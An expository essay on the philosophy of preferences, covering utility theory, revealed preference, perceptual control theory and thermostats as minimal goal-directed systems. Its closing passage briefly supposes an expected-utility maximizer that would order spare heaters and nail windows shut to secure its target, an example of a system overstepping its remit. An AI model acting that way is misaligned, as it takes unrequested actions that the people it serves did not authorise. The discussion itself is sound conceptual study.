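# What it means for a human, an animal or a machine to have preferences

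## What is being defined, and what a utility function is

A preference is a ranking of one thing against another from some agent's point of view. One person can prefer tea to coffee and a friend coffee to tea without either being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they need two objects, whereas wanting needs only one, and subjective because they belong to an agent, unlike the claim that one thing is better than another. Economists use the notion to explain what people buy, decision theorists to work out what a rational person would choose, and some moral philosophers to say what makes a life go well. No single account yet serves all these disciplines, and people now use the word outside them, for animals and machines.

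*Post your utility function*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes its writer's attempt to list some personal wants and give each a number of points. The attempt failed because many pairs of wants seemed impossible to compare, and two months later the numbers looked completely wrong. The replies included a long dispute over whether people's preferences concern the world itself or only their own picture of it. One participant argued that humans are like thermostats, since both respond to an input and a setting, and that "preference" is a label human brains attach to behaviour they are trying to predict. An opponent gave the example of a burglar alarm, which determines by itself when to call the police and in doing so carries out some of its owner's values.

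The first participant then asked what definition of preference could fit an alarm system, a thermostat and a human. The answer was that a preference is an order on lotteries over possible worlds, and that an agent looks for actions that will put the world as high in this order as possible. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The first participant agreed that this was a useful technical notion, but thought it unrelated to the common, "felt" meaning of the word.

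The answer leaves out more than feeling. An order on lotteries is a precise object, and nothing in it is specific to brains, so in principle an alarm could have one. The answer describes the form of a preference but doesn't explain what would have to be true of the alarm for it to have this order rather than another, or any order at all. The form comes from decision theory and is worth stating in full, because nearly every later dispute is about some part of it.

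### The preference relation

Decision theorists start from a single relation between options, "at least as good as" for a given agent, which they call the preference relation. They use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers tea to coffee if tea is at least as good as coffee for her and coffee is not at least as good as tea. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.

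The relation is complete if the agent ranks or ties every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Both conditions seem reasonable for drinks, but completeness seems less so for a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the encyclopedia. The LessWrong post describes a similar difficulty. Its writer asked "if I had X, would I take Y instead?", then asked the reverse, and kept answering no to both. The two refusals could mean that the wants were incomparable. They could also mean indifference, or the well-known human reluctance to give up what one already has, as a commenter suggested.

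How serious such gaps are depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are just choices, completeness is guaranteed, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If preferences are judgments that explain choices, as most philosophers and decision theorists take them to be, a person may have no judgment about pandas and pyramids. Anyone who applies the formal theory to a new kind of system has therefore already taken a position on whether a forced choice counts as a ranking.

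A famous defence of transitivity is the money pump, which Donald Davidson and colleagues worked out in 1955 from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Suppose a drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and will pay ten cents for any swap to something she prefers. She starts with tea and pays to swap it for water, then coffee, then tea again, which leaves her with what she started with and thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she has a second good, such as money, that she can give up in small amounts no matter how many swaps she has already paid for. It doesn't apply to agents that have no such good, which may well include thermostats.

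Sensible people also seem to break the condition in some cases. Someone might be offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. If they cannot taste a single grain, they are indifferent between every cup and its neighbour, but may still prefer the first cup to the last. Davidson's bolder reply to critics of transitivity was to compare "preferred to" with "longer than". A relation that ran in circles would not be length, and in the same way a ranking that ran in circles would not be preference. On this view, it is unclear whether an animal that chooses in circles has any preferences among the options.

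### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 10, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.9 and 1. Decision theorists call such a function ordinal because it represents only the order of the options. With finitely many options, one exists exactly when the agent's preference relation is complete and transitive.

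Ordinal numbers are no use for gambles. Suppose the drinker must choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or water. With the first set of numbers, the coin toss averages 2, the same as coffee. With the second, it averages 5.5, well above coffee. With the third, it averages 2, below coffee's 2.9. All three sets describe the same ranking of drinks, so the ranking alone cannot determine whether the drinker prefers the coffee or the coin toss.

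Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got around this by using gambles to measure utility. If we set the utility of water at 0 and tea at 1, we can find the utility of coffee by offering the drinker a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. We vary *p* until she is indifferent between the two. If this happens at *p* = 0.75, coffee has the same utility as that gamble. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so coffee's utility is also 0.75. If she had instead been indifferent at *p* = 0.1, coffee's utility would be 0.1, only slightly higher than water's.

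If she ranks gambles by expected utility, this number means she will take an 80 per cent chance of tea over a sure coffee, but not a 60 per cent chance.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Water at 1, coffee at 4 and tea at 5 would describe the same preferences, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. The ratio of the gaps stays the same, with the step from water to coffee three times the step from coffee to tea. Because the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, different agents' utilities are not on a common scale. Someone who loves tea and someone who finds it the least bad drink on offer can both have exactly these utilities. Comparing a mink's utility function with a human's therefore doesn't show which of them cares more.

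### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The construction assumed that the drinker values gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences themselves:

- Completeness: the agent ranks or ties every pair of gambles.
- Transitivity: the ranking of gambles contains no circles.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
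- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B or some third thing is at least as good as one that gives A or the same third thing, with the same probabilities.

Continuity guaranteed that the search for *p* would succeed. It has odd consequences when the stakes are very unequal. A LessWrong post, *VNM expected utility theory*, notes that someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small, nonzero chance of immortality to get the green pair. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but most of them would take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

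Independence describes actual human choices less well. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample in the 1950s. In one version, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500. The second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to these sums fits both choices.

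Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for one gamble than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Results of this type are called representation theorems, and preferences that a utility function describes in this way are called representable.

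The proof starts with an agent who already ranks every gamble that can be built from the outcomes, and it derives the numbers from that ranking. It contains nothing about where the ranking comes from or what kind of thing can have one. Tea has a utility of 1 because the drinker ranks it at the top, so its utility is not her reason for choosing it. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, warns against imagining utility as a separate good that an agent pursues ice cream to get. The agent also does not need to have the function written down anywhere inside it.

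Arbital's example also shows that many utility functions can fit the same few choices. An agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, so it prefers a sure vanilla to a 50 per cent chance of chocolate, and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate to a sure vanilla. Any value for chocolate between about 7.2 and 10 would lead to the same choices. The uniqueness in the theorem depends on unlimited comparisons, which no experimenter can collect from a person, let alone an animal. A further worry is that any behaviour fits some utility function if there is enough freedom in describing the outcomes.

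### How "utility" stopped meaning pleasure

"Utility" originally had a quite different meaning. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in the philosopher John Broome's *Utility* (1991), used the word for an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists after him mostly assumed that people seek pleasure, and explained preference in terms of it, so that a person preferred whatever gave her more pleasure. Around 1900 Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked this view. Pareto argued that nobody could measure quantities of pleasure, so economists should make do with rankings. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility a way of representing it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference by choice alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later brought back utility numbers that represented more than an order, but they constructed those numbers from preferences.

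Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists, and more recently philosophers, use "utility" both for the number that represents a person's preferences and, in the old sense, for how well off she is, and then confuse the two. The drinker's 0.75 may differ from how much she enjoys coffee. Perhaps she enjoys coffee exactly half as much as tea, counting from water, and holds out for a 75 per cent chance of tea because she hates the risk of ending up with water. The number mixes her enjoyment with her attitude to risk, and her choices among gambles do not separate the two.

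Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square all of a person's utilities and say that she maximizes the expected square root of the new numbers. Her behaviour would be the same, so there is no special reason to treat the original scale as a measure of her welfare. A utility function written for a thermostat is therefore no evidence that the thermostat enjoys anything. The questioner on LessWrong was right that the technical notion differs from the felt one, and economists had deliberately separated the two decades earlier.

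### What a definition has to do

If the formal theory does not settle what it takes to have a preference, we need a definition that does. There are three reasonable tests for such a definition.

A definition of having preferences should cover the clear cases. A person who always orders tea has a preference, and so does a dog that leaves the bread and eats the meat. People who choose as Allais described also clearly have preferences, but they don't satisfy the four axioms, so having preferences can't be defined as satisfying them. At most the axioms describe rational preferences.

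A definition of preference should also exclude something. A stone released on a hillside ends up in the valley, and if a definition implies that the stone prefers valleys, then finding that a language model has preferences in the same sense is uninformative. The thermostat is a harder case because thoughtful people disagree about whether it has preferences, so a definition can include or exclude it and still pass this test.

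The last test is neutrality. A neutral definition favours no kind of system and does not assume the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it. If preferring requires feeling, anyone who doubts that machines feel can rule out machine preferences without examining a machine. A definition that requires only that some ranking fit the behaviour also decides the question in advance, in the machines' favour. Neutrality is the hardest test to pass, because almost any definition with content will suit some systems better than others.

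Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have developed four main views of what preferences are. On the first, preferences are patterns in choice, so someone prefers tea to coffee if they take tea, or are disposed to take it, when both are on offer. On the second, preferences are what a system steers toward, meaning the outcomes it keeps bringing about when circumstances change. On the third, a system has whichever preferences belong to the interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour as a whole. On the fourth, preferences are internal states that play a certain role, such as combining with beliefs to produce action.

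## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

In 1938 Samuelson aimed to explain what consumers buy without mentioning preference or utility. Nobody can observe a ranking or a quantity of pleasure in a shopper's head, and he wanted a theory built from things an observer can record, such as prices, incomes and purchases. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, quotes him describing this aim as "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

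Later economists turned this method into a claim about what preferences are. On this view, preferring tea is just choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Economists call the view revealed preference theory, although the phrase does not appear in the 1938 article and some scholars doubt that Samuelson held the view.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that people use the name "revealed preference theory" for three things: a set of tools for working out utility functions from purchases, a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences simply are patterns in choice. Only the third defines preferences, but much of its appeal comes from how well the tools work.

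### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a customer spends $12 a week at a café. In the first week tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and she buys four of each. In the second week the prices swap, so that tea costs $2 and coffee $1. Here are her first purchase and two things she might buy in the second week:

| Purchase | Cost at first week's prices | Cost at second week's prices |
|---|---|---|
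| 4 teas, 4 coffees | $12 | $12 |
| 2 teas, 8 coffees | $18 | $12 |
| 5 teas, 2 coffees | $9 | $12 |

If she buys two teas and eight coffees in the second week, she reveals that she prefers them to four of each, which she could still have afforded. Her choice in the first week doesn't conflict with this, because two teas and eight coffees would have cost $18 that week.

If she buys five teas and two coffees instead, her choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom. She bought four of each in the first week, when five teas and two coffees would have cost $9, and then bought five teas and two coffees in the second week, when she could have afforded four of each. Under the axiom, if a consumer buys bundle B when she can afford bundle C, she never buys C at other prices when she can afford B.

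The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time. With three or more goods, a customer can obey it and still choose in a cycle, taking A over B one week, B over C the next, and C over A the week after. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to exclude cycles of any length. He showed that a consumer who obeys the stronger axiom buys just what someone maximizing a utility function would buy. Utility theory also implies a certain symmetry between the effect of coffee's price on tea purchases and the effect of tea's price on coffee purchases, which Samuelson could not derive from the weak axiom. At first he said he couldn't see that this mattered. After Houthakker's axiom made the derivation possible, as Beck recounts, Samuelson declared that he had been after the full set of implications all along.

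Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. For the customer who moved to two teas and eight coffees, his method allows a function in which a purchase's utility is the smaller of two totals. The first total is the number of teas plus twice the number of coffees. The second is twice the number of teas, plus the number of coffees, plus 3. Four of each has a utility of 12, and two teas with eight coffees has a utility of 15. At the first week's prices, the first total equals the purchase's cost in dollars, so nothing she could afford had a utility above 12. At the second week's prices, the second total equals the cost plus 3, so nothing she could afford had a utility above 15. In both weeks, she therefore made a purchase with the highest utility within her budget.

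Such a function also yields predictions. If both drinks cost $1.50, this one implies that she will buy three teas and five coffees, or two teas and six coffees. Other functions that fit the same two weeks would predict something else, so economists usually assume a particular family of functions and use the data to choose among them. For the customer who moved to five teas and two coffees there is no function to find, as long as more of a drink always means more utility. (Without that condition, a function that gave every purchase the same number would fit any record at all.)

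### A definition that needs no theory of minds

None of this mentions what goes on inside the customer. The arithmetic would be the same if the customer were a rat and the prices were lever presses. The view therefore seems a good candidate for a definition that covers people, animals and machines. Someone who adopts it can ask what a mink prefers without first deciding whether the mink has desires.

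*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known recent defence of this view, and answers economists who want to put more psychology into their models. Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that Gul and Pesendorfer treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. They hold that someone prefers one thing to another exactly when she would choose it if given the opportunity, and that economists should describe and predict choices, not study their psychological causes.

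The philosopher Christopher Clarke adds that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so it need not match everyday usage. An economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind, then use the same word at work for patterns in choice. This protects the view from many objections based on everyday usage, but it also narrows its scope. The view's philosophical defenders are mostly talking about economic models, so anyone who wants to define preference in general as a pattern in choice has to argue for more than they do.

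Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the most developed case. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how each works. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory of consistent choice can cover all these cases if it doesn't specify what causes the choices. But as Beck replies, a functional definition, which identifies a preference by the job a state does and ignores what the state is made of, can also leave most of the psychological mechanisms unspecified.

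Thoma's more original argument starts from her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the house. Her flatmate's everyday explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. If he tries to fit a preference relation to "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", he gets a contradiction. He can't call her indifferent, because on either day she would have gone to some trouble to find her chosen drink if he had misplaced it. So he has to describe the options more finely, as coffee on a day without a meeting and tea on a day with one. To cover other mornings, he must add whether she is late, whether the milk is running out, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is present.

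Thoma argues that people often choose without having any desires about options like these. On the first morning she was half asleep and thought only of coffee. She had formed no attitude toward the option "coffee without a meeting, while not late and with enough milk", though she might have formed one later if someone had asked about her choice. Her real desires are coarser, such as liking the taste of coffee and wanting to be calm in meetings. These desires do not appear in the model, so the preferences that do are best read as descriptions of what she chooses. We can still infer her coarser desires from the model by noticing which features make a difference to her choices.

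The argument shows that the preferences in choice models are not everyday desires, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they are choices. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, objects that Thoma's choices are no more fine-grained than her desires, since all she did was drink coffee one day and tea the next. The modeller added the details about the meeting and the milk. Beck proposes that her preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on free days and to tea before meetings, whether or not she is aware of it. If someone observed her only on free days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every recorded choice and still be wrong about that mechanism. This is a good objection to defining preferences by recorded choices, but not to a definition that also counts the choices she would have made, because she would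 have chosen tea on a meeting day.

### The two diners

The standard argument against the view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala illustrates it with two men who eat at the same restaurant. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, so a preference can't be the same thing as a choice. This problem didn't arise for Samuelson because he assumed consumers knew everything relevant about what they were buying.

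A defender can answer that Tony *would* choose Vesuvio if he believed it was open. This distinguishes the two men correctly, but it refers to a belief. Guala replies that the theory now relies on the kind of psychological concept it was supposed to eliminate. Defining beliefs by behaviour as well would not help, because we can infer Tony's beliefs from his behaviour only if we already know his preferences.

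Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She argues that the theory has to refer to what agents believe about their options, but to nothing else about their minds. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions on how to describe an option. The description has to fit the agent's beliefs about the option, and it has to include any feature the agent perceives whose absence would change her choice. On this approach, Vesuvio was never among Tony's options, so we can't infer from his dinner how he ranks it. Hausman finds it awkward that we then can't say that Tony and Vincent made the same choice, or see from their behaviour what each was choosing between.

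Beck's main rebuttal concerns the condition about features. Suppose Tony believes that Vesuvio has a wood-fired oven and green walls. If he would choose differently without the oven but not without the green walls, the description of the option includes the oven and leaves out the walls. Beck thinks the obvious explanation is that Tony's preferences are about ovens and not about walls. Thoma would then be using information about Tony's preferences, under another name, to describe his options.

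Thoma can reply to this rebuttal that she is using only facts about how Tony's choices change when his beliefs change. Insisting that these are really facts about a motive behind the choices assumes that the motive is more than the pattern, which is what the two sides disagree about. Her reply to the argument from belief therefore holds, but its concession about beliefs makes the view harder to apply outside economics. Shoppers mostly know what they are buying, and an economist can usually guess what they believe. Finding out what a mink or a language model takes its options to be may be as hard as finding out what it prefers. A mink that never opens the door to a pool may dislike swimming or may not know that the pool is there. The view still needs no theory of desire, but it needs some theory of minds to work out what the chooser believes.

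### Can a pattern cause a choice?

The other standard argument against this view is that it leaves preferences unable to explain choices. We ordinarily say that someone ordered falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference is just the pattern of her orders, this seems to mean that she ordered it because she ordered it. Some defenders accept that preferences don't explain choices. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2023) quotes Ken Binmore, who says that it is a mistake to think that anyone chooses an option because its utility is higher or even because she prefers it. For him, her choosing it is our reason for saying that she prefers it.

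A milder response defends the theory as useful but gives up the causal claim, on the grounds that some explanations don't cite causes. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared the theory to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the mapmaker drew it only from the terrain. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2019) develops a position of this sort, on which we explain things by fitting them into a wider pattern. But a map of England doesn't explain why there are hills in Cumbria, and an economist who wants to know why people buy falafel may want a causal explanation.

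Other defenders try to keep the causal claim by adopting an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. On this account, perhaps one choice can cause another. Take a drinker who picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, as the independence axiom requires. To test whether her choice of coffee causes her choice of coin toss, we would have to change what she picks and leave everything else in her unchanged. Beck's example of such a change is the lemonade seller in the Marx Brothers' film *Duck Soup*, who keeps reaching for his own hat and ending up with a different one. If someone tricked the drinker's hand onto the tea in this way, she would still pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever produces both choices would be unchanged. The reply therefore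 fails, because Beck is right that the two choices have a common cause and neither causes the other.

Vredenburgh has since offered a better account of how revealed preferences can explain outcomes. She takes a revealed preference to be a disposition, a simple rule for what an agent does in certain circumstances, and illustrates its explanatory role with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal to a square. Each animal has a threshold. A dog with a threshold of 40 per cent stays where it is if at least 40 per cent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square that meets its threshold. When the groups are of similar size and share a threshold, they end up randomly mixed if the threshold is below a third and segregated if it is above. The threshold is a cause of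 the outcome by the interventionist test, because changing the threshold changes the outcome.

The animals may behave this way for different reasons. Some may dislike the other group, and others may like a mixed neighbourhood but not want to be badly outnumbered. As long as they follow the same rule, the same neighbourhoods result. Vredenburgh argues that an explanation in terms of the rule is better because it leaves out details that make no difference. She grants that psychology usually gives a better explanation of why one person made one choice.

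Beck's objection about the tricked hand doesn't apply here, because we change the whole rule and not a single move. This reply succeeds, but the view it defends is no longer quite that preferences are patterns in choice. A dog that always has plenty of dogs around it never moves. Its record of choices is the same whether its threshold is 10 per cent or 40, but the threshold affects what it would do if its neighbours left. Something about the dog has to make it true that it would move at one point and not another. Beck asks how a similar proposal would differ from the functional view that preferences are inner states with a certain role. Vredenburgh answers that some dispositions don't belong to the agent alone. She borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant taking a crooked path home across a beach. The path is complicated because the beach is, so we shouldn't expect to find all of that complexity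 in the ant.

### Choices as evidence

Many economists who speak of revealed preference mean something weaker than any of this. Guala distinguishes the claim that preferences are behaviour from the claim that behaviour manifests them. On the second, weaker claim, Tony's dinner is evidence about his preferences, as a cough is evidence about an infection. The dinner can mislead us, and we interpret it using whatever else we know.

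The arguments from belief and causality do not count against the weaker claim that choices are only evidence of preferences. Neither does another objection Moscati reports, that economists routinely assume preferences about things nobody can choose. A player in a game has preferences among outcomes that depend on the other players' moves, and a voter can prefer one winner to another although no single voter decides who wins. Anyone who equates preferences with choices has to say what the voter would choose if she alone decided the election. On the weaker claim, she can have the preference without ever being able to act on it.

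The weaker claim also gives us no reason to ignore other evidence. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony doesn't give because he believes that nobody else will, and he is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret isn't a choice, but it is a good reason to expect him to contribute if his neighbours start to. Beck argues that someone who identifies preferences with choices can't easily explain why the regret should count as evidence before Tony's behaviour changes. Such a person could treat the regret as another sign of what Tony would do, but would then be giving up the rule that only choices count, which was much of what attracted economists like Gul and Pesendorfer to the theory.

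The methods of Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat remain usable despite these objections, because they work equally well whether purchases are the preferences or only evidence of them. But they assume that we can already recognize a choice. A customer who buys tea has clearly chosen something, and a rat that presses one lever and leaves another probably has too. When a thermostat turns on the heating at 19 degrees, an observer could record either that it chose heat over cold or that a switch closed. The observer has to decide between these descriptions before the axioms can be applied.

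## The view that preferences are what a system steers toward

On a second view, to prefer an outcome is to bring it about, or at least keep pushing toward it, despite obstacles. Someone who likes a warm room will shut the window when it gets cold, and if the window is stuck she may light a fire instead. Her actions vary, but the room ends up warm each time. Because this view defines preferences by results, it avoids the question of whether a switch closing counts as a choice.

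### Torpedoes, perceptions and blenders

The idea took shape during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, to this work. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock's is not, because its movement has no final condition to reach, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose.

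They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and made it more precise with the engineering concept of negative feedback. A system with negative feedback registers how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce that distance. They thought people work this way too. Someone lifting a glass of water chooses the goal of getting it to her mouth, not a sequence of muscle contractions. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, much as a badly tuned machine overshoots in one direction and then further in the other.

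Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that a single analysis of behaviour works for machines and organisms. Their definition of purposeful behaviour excludes a stone that rolls into a valley, because the behaviour has to be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for what it does. The definition is a promising start because it rules some things out without favouring organisms over machines.

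William Powers developed feedback into a general theory of human and animal behaviour. In *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, he credits Wiener and another early cyberneticist, Ross Ashby, as his main inspirations and dates the theory to 1953. Its central claim is that people control what they perceive, not what they do. In a demonstration from *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), participants use a mouse to move a white dot around a red square. The program distorts the link between mouse and dot, so the hand travels in an almost perfect circle. Participants think their hand is moving in a square, and the impression persists even when they know about the circle.

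The theory includes a method for finding out what someone is controlling, which an article in The Psychologist describes as disturbing what the person perceives in various ways and observing which actions follow. In another demonstration by Powers and colleagues, a ball on a screen drifts sideways, changes shape and rocks up and down, all at once. A slider affects all three, and the participant secretly picks one to hold steady for a minute. The computer almost always identifies the chosen feature, because that feature hardly changes. The participant's slider movements cancel the disturbances to it, while the other two features vary with the slider. Unlike an economist studying purchases, the experimenter doesn't need a list of options or a record of choices, but does need to have thought of the right feature to measure.

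The most recent version of the view concerns AI. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. If a blender spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as though it had goals. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves already wants checkmate in this sense. Soares makes no claim about inner states, and uses the definition to argue that AI systems will show more of this behavior as they get better at long tasks.

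### A thermostat in a draught

The thermostat is the standard simple case. Suppose one is set to 20 degrees and turns the heater on when its sensor reading falls to 19 and off when it rises to 21. The room loses 2 degrees an hour, and the heater adds 6. With the heater off, the room cools from 21 to 19 in an hour. With it on, the room warms by a net 4 degrees an hour and returns to 21 in half an hour, so the heater runs a third of the time.

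Now someone opens a window, and the draught doubles the heat loss to 4 degrees an hour. The room cools from 21 to 19 in half an hour and takes an hour to warm up again, so the heater runs two thirds of the time. The temperature still stays between 19 and 21. The device has no sensor for draughts and no instructions about windows, but it runs the heater just enough longer to make up for the draught.

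A utility function for this thermostat might be minus the square of the distance from 20 degrees, so 20 degrees has a utility of 0, 19 and 21 have −1, and 17 has −9. This fits only roughly, because when the room warms to 20.5 degrees, the heater is still on and moves the temperature further from 20. A function with a flat top from 19 to 21 would fit better. The thermostat's behavior gives little support for either function's values outside that range. It shows one target and a direction to push in, which is much less than a complete ranking, because the device never chooses between 17 and 23 degrees, or between a certain 18 and a gamble.

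Other heaters vary their output continuously, and for these Powers and colleagues give an equation. In a simplified version, suppose the room would be at *D* degrees without heating, the set point is 20, and the heater raises the temperature by *G* degrees for every degree that the reading falls short. The room then settles at (20*G* + *D*) / (1 + *G*) degrees. The number *G* is called the loop gain. The table shows what happens when a cold spell lowers *D* from 5 to −5:

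| Loop gain | Room temperature when *D* is 5 | Room temperature when *D* is −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| 99 | 19.85 | 19.75 |

With no gain, the weather determines the room's temperature, but with a gain of 99, a 10-degree drop outside changes it by only a tenth of a degree. A system can therefore steer toward something more or less strongly, and in simple devices we can measure how strongly.

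The room never quite reaches 20 degrees in any of these cases, so what a system steers toward can differ from what it achieves. If the first thermostat's room lost 8 degrees an hour, the room would get steadily colder even with the heater running all the time, but it would be odd to say that the thermostat had stopped preferring 20 degrees. A farmer who hopes for rain can't steer toward it at all, because she has no way to affect the weather. To count her hope as a preference, a defender of the view has to consider what she would do if she could affect it, just as a defender of the choice view had to consider how a voter would choose if she alone decided the election.

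### A candle under the sensor

Suppose someone closes the window and holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, which adds 8 degrees to the reading. In a room at 20 degrees the sensor now reads 28, so the heater stays off. After four and a half hours the room has cooled to 11 degrees and the sensor reads 19, so the heater comes on. From then on the room stays between 11 and 13 degrees, and the reading between 19 and 21.

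If the device was steering toward a warm room, the candle has made it fail. If it was steering toward a reading near 20, it is succeeding, even though the room is cold. Perhaps it had no target and only followed a rule about when to close a switch. The device's response to draughts can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same response.

By this view's standard, a thermostat's reading has a better claim than the room's temperature to be what the device controls, since the device keeps the reading steady against both draughts and candles near the sensor. We say that it controls the room because the room is what we care about. Powers would agree that the reading has the better claim, since *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) lists the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view among the blunders that had held psychology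 back.

A person who wanted a warm room would behave differently on finding the candle. She would move it or use another thermometer. Powers could reply that she is controlling a more complicated perception, such as the room's seeming warm by every check she can think of, since his theory allows for perceptions as abstract as principles. But if a perception can be that abstract, the claim that she controls her perceptions is hard to distinguish from the claim that she controls the world as best she can.

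### Does anyone prefer anything about the world?

Commenters on LessWrong who compared people to thermostats disagreed about whether we can prefer anything other than experiences. One side held that we can't, because everything that affects our decisions has to pass through our minds first. If someone says she would die to save others, this side answers that she must expect great satisfaction in her last moments.

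de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, replied that this argument confuses two things. When someone weighs up a plan, she pictures the futures it might lead to. All of this happens in her mind now. But what she looks at in each imagined future can be anything, such as how many people are alive or how many of them have ice cream. It needn't be her own state of mind in that future. A ranking based on the number of people alive can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as well as one based on pleasure.

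A commenter on the post gave an example in which your best friend is dying and you can choose one of two pills. If he takes the first, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you take the second, he dies, but you will believe he is well and living far away, and will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter expected people to choose the first pill, which makes the friend's future better but their own future experience worse.

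Another commenter objected that sense data are all an agent ever has, so a utility function can only take sense data as input. Any ranking of worlds that an agent could compute would then be a special kind of ranking of perceptions. The objection is right that a person's evidence comes from her perceptions, but wrong that she ranks those perceptions. You know from what you perceive today that the first pill will save your friend, even though your later perceptions would lead you to believe that he died. If you ranked futures by those later perceptions, you would take the second pill. A function over your whole history of perceptions could favour the first pill by giving a high number to any history in which you handed it over, but it would only record your choice and leave out that you made it for your friend.

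De Blanc's distinction shows that people can have preferences about the world. It holds even if you choose the first pill because the thought of your friend recovering is pleasant now, since that thought is about your friend.

When a person makes a decision, we can ask which features of the futures they imagine affect it. A thermostat has a current reading and a switch, and nothing in it represents a future room or a future reading. We can therefore judge what it steers toward only by how it responds to things like draughts and nearby candles.

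### Holding steady and maximizing

A system that maximized the expected value of a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees would do more than a thermostat does, even though its goal seems modest. A thermostat responds only to the temperature it measures, so it does nothing when the room is at 20 degrees. The maximizer would still have to account for the small chance that the heater will break or that someone will open a window. If it could, it would order a spare heater and nail the window shut, because each step makes 20 degrees slightly more likely tomorrow.

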